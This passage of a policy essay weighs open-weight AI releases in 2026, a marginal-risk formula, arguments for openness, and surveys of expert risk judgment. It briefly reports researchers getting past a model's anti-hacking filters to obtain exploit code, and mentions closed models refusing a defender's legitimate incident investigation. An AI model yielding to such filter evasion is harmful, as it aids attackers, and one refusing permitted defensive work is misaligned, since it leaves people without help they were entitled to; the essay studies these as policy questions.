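If openness makes software safer because more people can inspect it, the argument should apply most strongly to the strongest model, which Meta kept closed. Zuckerberg can answer that he never promised to release everything. He said in 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. But he didn't define that point in advance, so outsiders can't check whether Meta withheld Muse Wonder because it had reached that point or because it was worth more as a product.

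### Mythos, the American order and GLM-5.2

Release decisions came quickly in 2026, and several were reactions to others.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Approved partners |
| 8 April | Meta launches Muse Spark | Users of Meta's services |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5), approved partners (Mythos 5) |
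| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both | No customers, because Anthropic suspends both |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights | Anyone |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public (Fable 5), some US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| July | Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3's weights | Anyone |
| August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights after a delay | Anyone |
| 15 October | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open's weights | Anyone, but large hosting services need an agreement |

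Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in capabilities, as it explained in the system card, the document describing the model and its safety tests. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in important software. It hoped to offer models of this strength widely once it had better safeguards, and planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Willison called the dangers credible and thought that extra time for trusted security teams was a reasonable trade for restricted access.

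Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling its best model to everyone, which is evidence against the idea that its safety concerns were only a cover for profit. But it lost less than it might seem, because it still had other models to sell, the announcement brought it attention, and some of the largest technology companies became partners in the programme. Two months later, it had also found a way to sell the same abilities with more restrictions.

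Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has automated filters, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the government required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched both off for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no written details of the concern, and that such a standard would stop nearly all new models. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair legal process.

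Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. This is an argument from marginal risk, which advocates of open weights also use. This was the right comparison to make, but Anthropic had a large financial stake in the result. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

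The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which would mean the model was about as safe when the government stopped it as when it allowed it to return.

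Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, with open weights and a licence that permits almost any use. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment three weeks later, on 8 July. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model from the previous December. The model would help develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it resisted trick prompts better than other Chinese open models.

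Within one week, the US government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model with strong safeguards, and a Chinese company published GLM-5.2, a less capable model whose safeguards anyone could remove. Given the difference in capability, the government wasn't necessarily inconsistent about risk. But it could enforce its decision in an evening because Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5, and it had no comparable way to act against the copies of GLM-5.2. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

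### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models, including by sanctioning laboratories it accused of "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one). American companies worried that a crackdown would hurt open models in general.

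On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, and the list later grew to more than 250 names.

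Most of the letter is about economics. Its signatories argued that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let small firms and universities build on advanced models. They asked the government to help researchers get computing power, to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and to treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone uses it unlawfully.

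The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that could break in ways outsiders couldn't see. They compared open models to open-source software, where they said transparency had proved more secure than secrecy.

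At least one recent case supported the point about defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models prevented those models from helping. The case shows that an open model can help a defender, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers. The signatories did not estimate that balance or name a level of ability at which a developer should keep its weights private.

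Many of the signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, so free models can increase demand for what they sell. That doesn't explain as well why OpenAI and Google signed, since they earn money from closed models. But they gave up little by signing. The letter didn't oblige anyone to release anything, both companies already offered some smaller open models, and refusing would have invited the criticism that Anthropic was getting.

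Anthropic didn't sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to defend its business. The Next Web reported that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the missing names were "far more interesting" than the signatures. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that Google and OpenAI had left Anthropic alone to defend a business model all three depended on.

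Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access and customer control, and about competition for at least some uses. His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, whether or not it published the weights. His second worry was misuse, where he thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones. But he didn't expect a ban on their use by American businesses to help, because it was unlikely to cover criminals.

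Amodei proposed three measures instead: stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He read the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers, and he rejected both claims. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

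His wording was a little unfair to the signatories, who had written that openness "may" be important to safety, not that it always helps. But he was right that they had given much more space to how openness could help than to how it could fail. He also treated his own view as uncertain, calling the opposite of their claim "at least as likely", and wanted the question tested.

His proposals would also benefit Anthropic. Restrictions on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and mandatory tests would cost it less than they would cost a company that had never run any. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, and said this had never been his goal. He had published the same worries six months earlier, so he didn't invent them in response to Kimi K3. But Anthropic was already selling access to closed models then, so the earlier date doesn't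 show whether he was motivated by those worries or by commercial interest.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find security flaws. It spent the two-week delay in August strengthening the safeguards while its security partners tried the model. The company presented the model as a benefit to defenders, writing on X that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces", and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. According to Axios, it also admitted that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

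GPT-2's critics had complained that OpenAI was waiting for a fix that didn't exist. Z.ai's partners could make use of their two weeks, because programmers can fix a software flaw once someone reports it. The company said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. But two weeks is short compared with the 90 days Google's security team normally gives a software maker to fix a single flaw before publishing the details.

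Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, which suggests it expected to improve the safeguards and then release the weights, though it could have changed its mind if the results were bad. It had commercial reasons to keep the wait short, since open weights had helped build its reputation and competitors such as Moonshot AI were releasing strong models too.

### What developers now test and what they still dispute

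Developers of open models now do more before a release than DeepSeek did in January 2025. OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous, Z.ai delayed releasing its weights, and Meta checked Muse Spark Open against thresholds it had written down. Many large developers have published such thresholds since a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies agreed to set out what they would do if a model proved too dangerous. Zhang describes these policies as if-then commitments, under which the developer must add specified safeguards or withhold the model if it passes a certain level of capability in a field such as biology.

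A company that sets its own threshold, runs its own test and judges the result can still favour the answer it wants. The tests are also getting harder to interpret. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had already put that model on sale. A developer that releases open weights might get an equally unclear result, and it couldn't correct a mistake after releasing them.

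Governments haven't settled on a default policy for open-weight models. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor these models but not yet restrict them. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release them, and a year after that the same administration was considering measures against Chinese ones. Official bodies in Britain and the United States accept that withholding weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang found that neither had a clear procedure for deciding when to withhold them.

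The companies disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. The signatories of the July letter wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict a model. Amodei wanted every sufficiently capable model tested before release, which puts the burden on the developer. If a model first causes serious harm after its weights are public, a rule that requires demonstrated harm can only protect people from later models.

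## The arguments that carry a commitment to openness into a risk estimate

Whoever bears the burden of proof, somebody has to estimate how much harm a release would cause. People who favour release tend to rely on five arguments, and their effects are easier to see with the estimate written as a formula:

change in expected harm = N × (p1 − p0) × H − D

N is the number of people who would attempt some kind of attack in a year. Each has a chance p1 of succeeding with the model and p0 without it. H is the average harm of a successful attack, and D is the harm that defenders prevent by using the model.

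Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals each attempt an attack, 3 per cent of attempts succeed with the model, each success costs its victims $1 million, and defenders use the model to prevent $5 million of harm. The model's net effect then depends heavily on p0.

| Success rate without the model (p0) | Extra successful attacks | Added harm | Harm prevented | Net effect of release |
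|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 2 | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million less harm |
| 2.5% | 5 | $5 million | $5 million | No change |
| 1% | 20 | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million more harm |

Two analysts who agree on everything except p0 can therefore disagree about whether the release makes people safer. The formula uses the difference between p1 and p0, not the ratio, because the same percentage increase adds more risk when the baseline is higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with the example that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

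The formula also treats N as fixed, which is often wrong. If the model is so easy to use that 500 more people try an attack, and 3 per cent succeed, they add $15 million of harm. Even with p0 at 2.8 per cent, the release would then increase harm by $12 million.

### Why testing a model doesn't settle the estimate

A laboratory can learn a lot about p1 by training a copy of its model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, and testing it on realistic tasks. But it can't learn from testing the model how often criminals succeed without it, or how many hospitals will use it to repair their networks.

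Analysts have to get those numbers elsewhere. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk that would exist without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and then has experts review the result. This works better for fraud, which happens every day, than for an engineered pandemic. In Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, Rishi Bommasani, a coauthor of Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk framework, said the risk is also hard to estimate because researchers aren't yet good at predicting how malicious people behave and can seldom trace a harm to a particular model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

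Prior commitments therefore have the most room to affect p0 and D. An analyst who hopes for release can settle on a p0 of 2.8 per cent, and one who hopes to stop it can settle on 1 per cent, because no test of the model will show that either figure is wrong. The difference between their figures does not establish that either analyst is biased.

In work on the quantitative method, researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, along with the reasons given for them. With many reviewers, and with some figures falsified upwards and others downwards, the same technique would test for asymmetric scrutiny, because a biased reviewer would catch mostly the errors that hurt her side.

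### "The information is already available"

This argument raises p0. If attackers can get the same help from a search engine, the model adds little.

Some studies of misuse have not compared models with existing sources of information. Researchers at MIT found that an open language model could provide accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information was on the internet. Stanford HAI, a research institute where some of them work, called the study a cautionary tale about leaving out this comparison. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness against existing alternatives.

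The best evidence comes from trials in which some people use the model and others use only the internet. Bommasani said in 2024 that OpenAI, the research institute RAND and Britain's AI Safety Institute had run such trials on biological weapons, and had generally found no statistically significant advantage over tools such as a search engine. Those results supported the argument as it applied to the models of the time, although a trial with few participants can miss a real effect. They support it less strongly now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have since added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

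Information can also be public without being usable. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, distinguished an attacker's chance of getting knowledge from the ability to apply it. They thought publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. A government laboratory may gain nothing from a release because it could do the work without it. A model that explains each step and corrects mistakes may help a much less skilled person who couldn't use a technical paper. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. Doing so makes p0 look higher than it is for everyone else.

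Fake sexual images show how the argument can fail even when its premise is true. People had made them with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open image models added considerable risk, because they let amateurs target a particular person. By 2024, according to Bommasani, the volume of child sexual abuse material online had risen about tenfold in a year or so, and much of the AI-generated material came from open models. Police couldn't always tell which pictures showed real children who needed rescuing.

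People say "It's on the internet anyway" by reflex when they don't ask who could have found the information and used it. Someone who means it as an estimate can name a result that would lower their p0, such as novices with the model completing a task that novices with a search engine can't.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

This is a claim about what p0 will soon be. If a rival is going to publish an equally dangerous model in three months, withholding this one prevents only three months of harm. In the bottom row of the table, that lowers the harm prevented from $15 million to about $3.75 million.

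Developers can check such predictions against how long rivals have taken in the past. GPT-2 had imitators within months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, but it was far behind Claude Mythos 5 at attacking hardened software, so its release didn't make Mythos 5's hacking ability freely available. The argument works only if the rival model has the same dangerous ability.

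Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should disregard whether others are likely to publish anyway and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten laboratories could each publish because they expect the other nine to, and their predictions would come true because they all acted on them.

That is a good rule for deciding whether to release a model, but not for estimating risk. An analyst who ignores a rival's imminent release will get p0 wrong. A laboratory can admit that a release elsewhere is likely and still withhold its own model, to give defenders a few months or to help establish a habit of restraint, as Connor Leahy did with his copy of GPT-2.

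Closed developers also use this argument. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, refer to risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubted that companies could accurately judge a competitor's model and safeguards. They also found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it could cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for allowing such comparisons.

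### The critics of marginal risk

The objection to the airline example applies to marginal risk more generally. If attackers succeed 1 per cent of the time without language models, and ten successive releases each raise the rate by 0.2 percentage points, each developer that compares its model with the previous one finds two extra successful attacks per thousand attempts. Together, the ten releases cause twenty. The top and bottom rows of the table could both describe the tenth release, because the top row compares it with the ninth model and the bottom row compares it with a world without models.

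*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently state which comparison they use, and recommends that they do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists still more baselines, including human performance and a company's own previous model, and warns that total risk can grow undetected. For open-weight models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls reliance on comparisons with earlier releases "a slippery slope".

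The online post *marginal risk is bs* more bluntly rejects the whole idea of marginal risk as another excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It imagines a biology laboratory with security so bad that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic every month. Few people would excuse the laboratory because others were just as careless.

One developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than the total risk, even when there are only a few developers. If three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2 per cent, and stopping one of them lowers it only to 96 per cent. Each developer can therefore correctly report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points while catastrophe is nearly certain. This example contradicts an argument made in the discussion of the post, that because there are only three to ten leading developers,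 one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total.

The critics are right that a small marginal risk can be part of an intolerable total. But they haven't shown that one developer could prevent much harm by holding back, and in this example it couldn't. A developer can use marginal risk to judge what its own decision would change, but governments need to consider the total when deciding whether to restrain everyone. Kapoor and colleagues didn't claim that their framework could serve both purposes, and they acknowledged that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't get developers to coordinate.

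### "The tool is neutral and the user is responsible"

If 30 criminals succeed and cost their victims $30 million, the loss is the same whether we blame the criminals, the developer or both. The argument about blame therefore doesn't by itself change any term of the risk formula. It adds a separate value judgment, that adults should be free to use general tools and should answer for what they do with them. Richard Stallman's comparison of software to a pen depends on that judgment.

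The mistake is to conclude that there wouldn't be much harm because any harm would be someone else's fault. Someone who has decided that only users are responsible has less reason to find out what users will do.

Responsibility can affect the estimate through deterrence. If the police can find and punish people who misuse a model, fewer people will try, which lowers N. This is plausible for an employee who misuses a program on a company computer, but much less so for an anonymous attacker in another country running a downloaded copy that nobody monitors. Low rates of arrest and conviction would therefore be evidence against relying on users' responsibility to limit harm.

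Open weights also make it harder to say which user is responsible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. If one of those people then causes harm with the model, the original developer, the team and the final user have all contributed. Kapoor and colleagues found that the field lacked settled norms for dividing responsibility between developers and users, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls it unclear who should be accountable for modified models.

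The people with the most to lose from a model's release may not be its users. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the phrase "let the users decide for themselves", which comes from computer security. It makes sense when users can decide whether to install a patch. But a person who gets a phone call in a relative's cloned voice hasn't chosen to use the model and may have no good way to protect herself.

### "Public scrutiny helps defenders"

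This argument increases D. It can mean that outsiders will find and fix flaws in the model itself, or that defenders will use the model to protect something else, such as a bank's computers. People often cite the history of computer security to support both claims.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace security specialists' distrust of systems that rely on secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A hidden flaw is still there for an attacker to find, and publishing a design lets more people look for flaws. Hall and colleagues add a condition from the security expert Bruce Schneier that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

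Kerckhoffs was writing about the system that someone is defending. A well-designed cipher stays secure when the enemy reads its design, but that doesn't mean a bank stays secure when thieves get a better tool for breaking in. His principle supports publishing how a bank's security works much more than it supports publishing a model that can attack the bank.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosure works well for ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own, so publication helps them less. Where these conditions don't hold, disclosure is riskier. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of its locks. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, building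 by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Many misuses of AI are more like the master key. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. No update can remove that habit, and people would lose something useful if they gave it up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a telephone company would have to monitor calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to select the fakes that it misses. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake-news model Grover, reports that articles that had passed through Grover's detector were harder to catch afterwards.

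In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, but they were writing mostly about fake text and voices. Models like GLM-5.3 that find flaws in software are closer to the original analogy with software security, because programmers can fix the flaws the models find. Defenders still need time to write fixes and get people to install them. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low, assuming that defenders would keep having better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The cyberattacks of 2026 are a first test of those assumptions.

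Advocates of release can also go wrong by using different baselines for attackers and defenders. If attackers could already use a model that is nearly as good, defenders usually could too, so the new release adds little to either p1 − p0 or D. The top row of the table needs an explanation because it gives attackers almost no benefit and defenders $5 million. One possible explanation is that closed models refuse legitimate security work, as happened to Hugging Face when it investigated a break-in, while criminals find ways around the refusals. An advocate who claims that attackers already have what they need but defenders would benefit greatly should have to show that this difference exists.

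Shevlane and Dafoe report that Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later released a language model in full, he wrote that these models did carry dangers, but that this was a reason for more openness, since researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. Socher may have learned something in between, and each position is reasonable on its own. But together they support openness whether or not a model is dangerous, so no finding about danger could favour withholding it.

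The argument that scrutiny helps would be weaker if defenders had a model for months and didn't fix the flaws they found with it, or if attackers regularly exploited flaws before fixes reached users. Anyone who believes the argument should be willing to say in advance how many such cases would change their mind.

### "Closed models concentrate power"

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for millions of people, while anyone can adapt an open one. They add that relying on a few products exposes many users to the same flaw. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors, for example, left a large part of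 the world's computers vulnerable at once.

Most people who argue that openness spreads power more widely are describing a benefit separate from the estimate of harm. Someone might value that benefit at $20 million, and so accept a release that causes $15 million of extra harm. Other people can dispute the $20 million, but this reasoning leaves the estimate of harm unchanged. It's more tempting to avoid the trade-off by deciding that the harm must be small.

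Seger's own work shows that someone can take the danger of concentrated power seriously without denying the danger of misuse. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models would be too risky to open, at least at first.

A risk estimate can also include concentration of power. A government with exclusive control of a powerful model might use it against its critics, and open models might help those critics resist. An advocate of openness who makes this argument should treat such abuse like any other misuse and say who would abuse the closed model, how likely that is, and how public weights would prevent it. The argument is weak if open models don't spread power. Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to increase competition among companies that build applications, but not among the few firms that supply chips and computing.

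The concern about power can also lead people to see every warning as a business tactic. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggested that the only reason to ban open models near the frontier "may be an anti-competitive one", since these models threaten the high prices that closed laboratories charge. Those laboratories do have that interest, but it isn't evidence about p1 or p0, because the model is equally dangerous whether the test result comes from a closed laboratory or from a university with nothing to sell.

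### Who has to prove what

When nobody can measure p0 or D well, the decision may depend on who has to supply the missing evidence. The signatories of the July 2026 letter wanted restrictions to respond to demonstrated harms. Özcan and colleagues put the burden on developers and warn that the absence of a widespread catastrophe "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That is a little too strong, because a quiet period is some evidence of safety, though weak, as it was after GPT-2. It is even weaker evidence when a new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

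*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that decisions about weights should rest on an analysis of costs and benefits, "not an ideological commitment" to publishing them. It calls releasing a model that can create weapons of mass destruction irresponsible. Although Z.ai's reputation rests on open weights, its framework with Concordia AI recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and suspending a release that crosses a red line. The company would usually judge for itself whether its model had crossed that line.

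The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they know the model best and can't undo a release. But if David Krueger is right that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, strictly demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban. Such a demand also leaves out what society loses when a developer doesn't release a model, a loss that Kapoor and colleagues noted their own framework doesn't count. The opposite rule, which puts the burden on those who want to restrict a release, requires evidence of harm that may arrive too late or never, because nobody can monitor downloaded copies.

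Either rule can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a developer thinks p0 is equally likely to be 2.8 per cent or 1 per cent, and that release would also bring $10 million of other benefits. Society gains $13 million from the release in the favourable case and loses $5 million in the unfavourable one. Releasing now is worth $4 million on average, which a rule requiring proof of safety would give up. But if the developer could first learn from a study which p0 is right, and release only in the favourable case, the average gain would be $6.5 million.

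The study is worth doing if it and the delay cost less than $2.5 million in total. If it would take years, or couldn't distinguish 1 per cent from 2.8 per cent, the developer would do better to decide with the evidence it has.

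## How values affect scientists' risk judgments in other fields

When nobody can measure a risk well, governments and companies usually ask experts to judge it. If scientific training kept values out of such judgments, a commitment to openness would have little effect on experts' estimates of the danger of a release. Researchers have studied whether values affect scientists' risk judgments in nanotechnology, toxicology and nuclear waste, where evidence was also thin.

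Some of their surveys measured perceived risk and others measured support for regulation, which are easy to confuse. Two people who agree about a danger can still want different rules, just as they can disagree about whether to release a model, so only differences in perceived risk could be a sign of bias.

### Nanoscientists and regulators

Nanotechnology uses particles and structures so small that a material can behave differently than it does in bulk. In 2007 the University of Wisconsin Survey Center asked 1,022 of the most frequently cited nanotechnology researchers in the United States whether they wanted regulation of academic and commercial nanotechnology research, and 363 completed the questionnaire. Those who saw more risk wanted more regulation. Economic conservatives wanted less regulation than economic liberals did, even after the analysis controlled for the risks and benefits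 each scientist saw. Social conservatism made no significant difference.

Gender, discipline and values together explained 15.7 per cent of the variation in support for regulation, so economic views alone explained less. More importantly, support for regulation is a policy opinion, which economic values can legitimately influence. The result doesn't show that conservative nanoscientists underestimated the danger or that liberal ones exaggerated it. It would mislead officials only if they treated scientists' support for regulation as a measure of how dangerous nanotechnology was.

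For *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014), Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues surveyed 404 American and Canadian experts in 2010 about the risks of nanomaterials. The experts developed nanomaterials, studied their effects on health and the environment, or worked for regulators.

| Group | People | Benefits outweigh risks | Benefits greatly outweigh risks | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials | 180 | 81% | 61% | 11% |
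| Health and safety scientists | 121 | 66% | 44% | 16% |
| Regulators | 103 | 58% | 28% | 23% |

The experts also rated the risk of 14 uses and situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics and in fuel additives. The developers gave the lowest ratings and the regulators the highest, although the three groups largely agreed on which were riskier.

Beaudrie and colleagues then looked for what explained these differences. They left social and political values out of the final analysis because these didn't significantly predict perceived risk. The best predictor was how risky a person considered ten other technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines. People also saw more risk if they thought the dangers of nanomaterials were new and uncertain, or if they favoured precaution. Once Beaudrie and colleagues had controlled for attitudes like these, a person's group no longer made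 a significant difference.

A preference for precaution may affect how scientists judge risk, but their judgments of risk could also produce the preference. The survey measured it partly by asking whether government should restrict commercial development until studies had shown how to control the risks. Anyone who already thinks nanomaterials are dangerous has a good reason to say yes. Only 16 per cent of the developers surveyed responded, and those who did may have been unusual.

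Social and political values did have a small but significant effect on experts' judgments about government. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2013) used the answers of the 254 American residents in the same survey to study whether experts thought federal agencies were ready to control the risks. All three groups thought they weren't, and the regulators were the most pessimistic.

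Other work also suggests that general outlook affects scientists' risk judgments less than the public's. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* describes a European survey in which the public's judgments reflected trust, perceived benefits and overall views of technology, while scientists' judgments reflected only trust.

### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists often have to estimate a chemical's danger to people from tests on rats and mice. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) studied how much such estimates depend on judgment by surveying 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon.

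Many of the Portland residents seemed to think that even a small exposure to a toxic chemical was almost certain to harm them, while the toxicologists knew from their training that harm depends on the dose. But the toxicologists disagreed among themselves about basic questions, and those in industry considered chemicals less harmful than those in universities and government did. In a shorter version of the article, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (Neil is Kraus's later name) called this last difference an affiliation bias.

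The industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than their colleagues that animal tests predict effects on people. But when a test found evidence of cancer, they tended to be less confident than their colleagues that the finding applied to people. That looks like asymmetric scrutiny, since cancer is the result that would hurt a chemical company most.

Toxicologists have technical reasons to treat cancer tests differently. Laboratories give the animals very large doses. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey of 312 British toxicologists, 85.5 per cent of whom thought such tests overestimate the danger to people because some cancers come from effects that occur only at high doses. General doubt about cancer tests is therefore not a sign of bias. But these reasons apply equally in universities and companies, so they don't explain why industry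 toxicologists had more doubts than others.

Toxicologists in British industry also viewed chemicals more favourably than academics did. Their salaries and colleagues may have influenced them, but people who think chemicals are mostly safe may also be more willing to work for a chemical company. Industry toxicologists may know more about how companies handle their products. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, but following the same people as they change jobs would help.

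In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues came closer to testing how toxicologists read evidence. They gave 150 Canadian toxicologists identical summaries of research on two real chemicals, without naming either. One summary covered four experiments on male and female rats and mice, and the toxicologists judged how strong the evidence of cancer was. The other described a rubber additive found in the teats of babies' bottles, and they judged how toxic it was and whether its use in the teats was acceptable.

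Slovic and colleagues found that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their employers, gender and worldviews. The researchers measured worldviews with statements on topics such as equality, individual freedom and the benefits of a high-technology society. Because the toxicologists had all read the same summaries, this is better evidence that values affect risk judgments than a survey of general opinions would be. But they may have had different experience with similar chemicals, so it isn't proof. The sample was also small, and only 14 per cent of those who replied, about 21 people, worked in industry.

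### Nuclear waste and the risk ratchet

In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) proposed that some elite groups' worry about new technologies such as nuclear power was partly a stand-in for criticism of American society. Later research on scientists found that their risk judgments were more clearly linked to their work than to their politics.

In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Regardless of field, those at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories.

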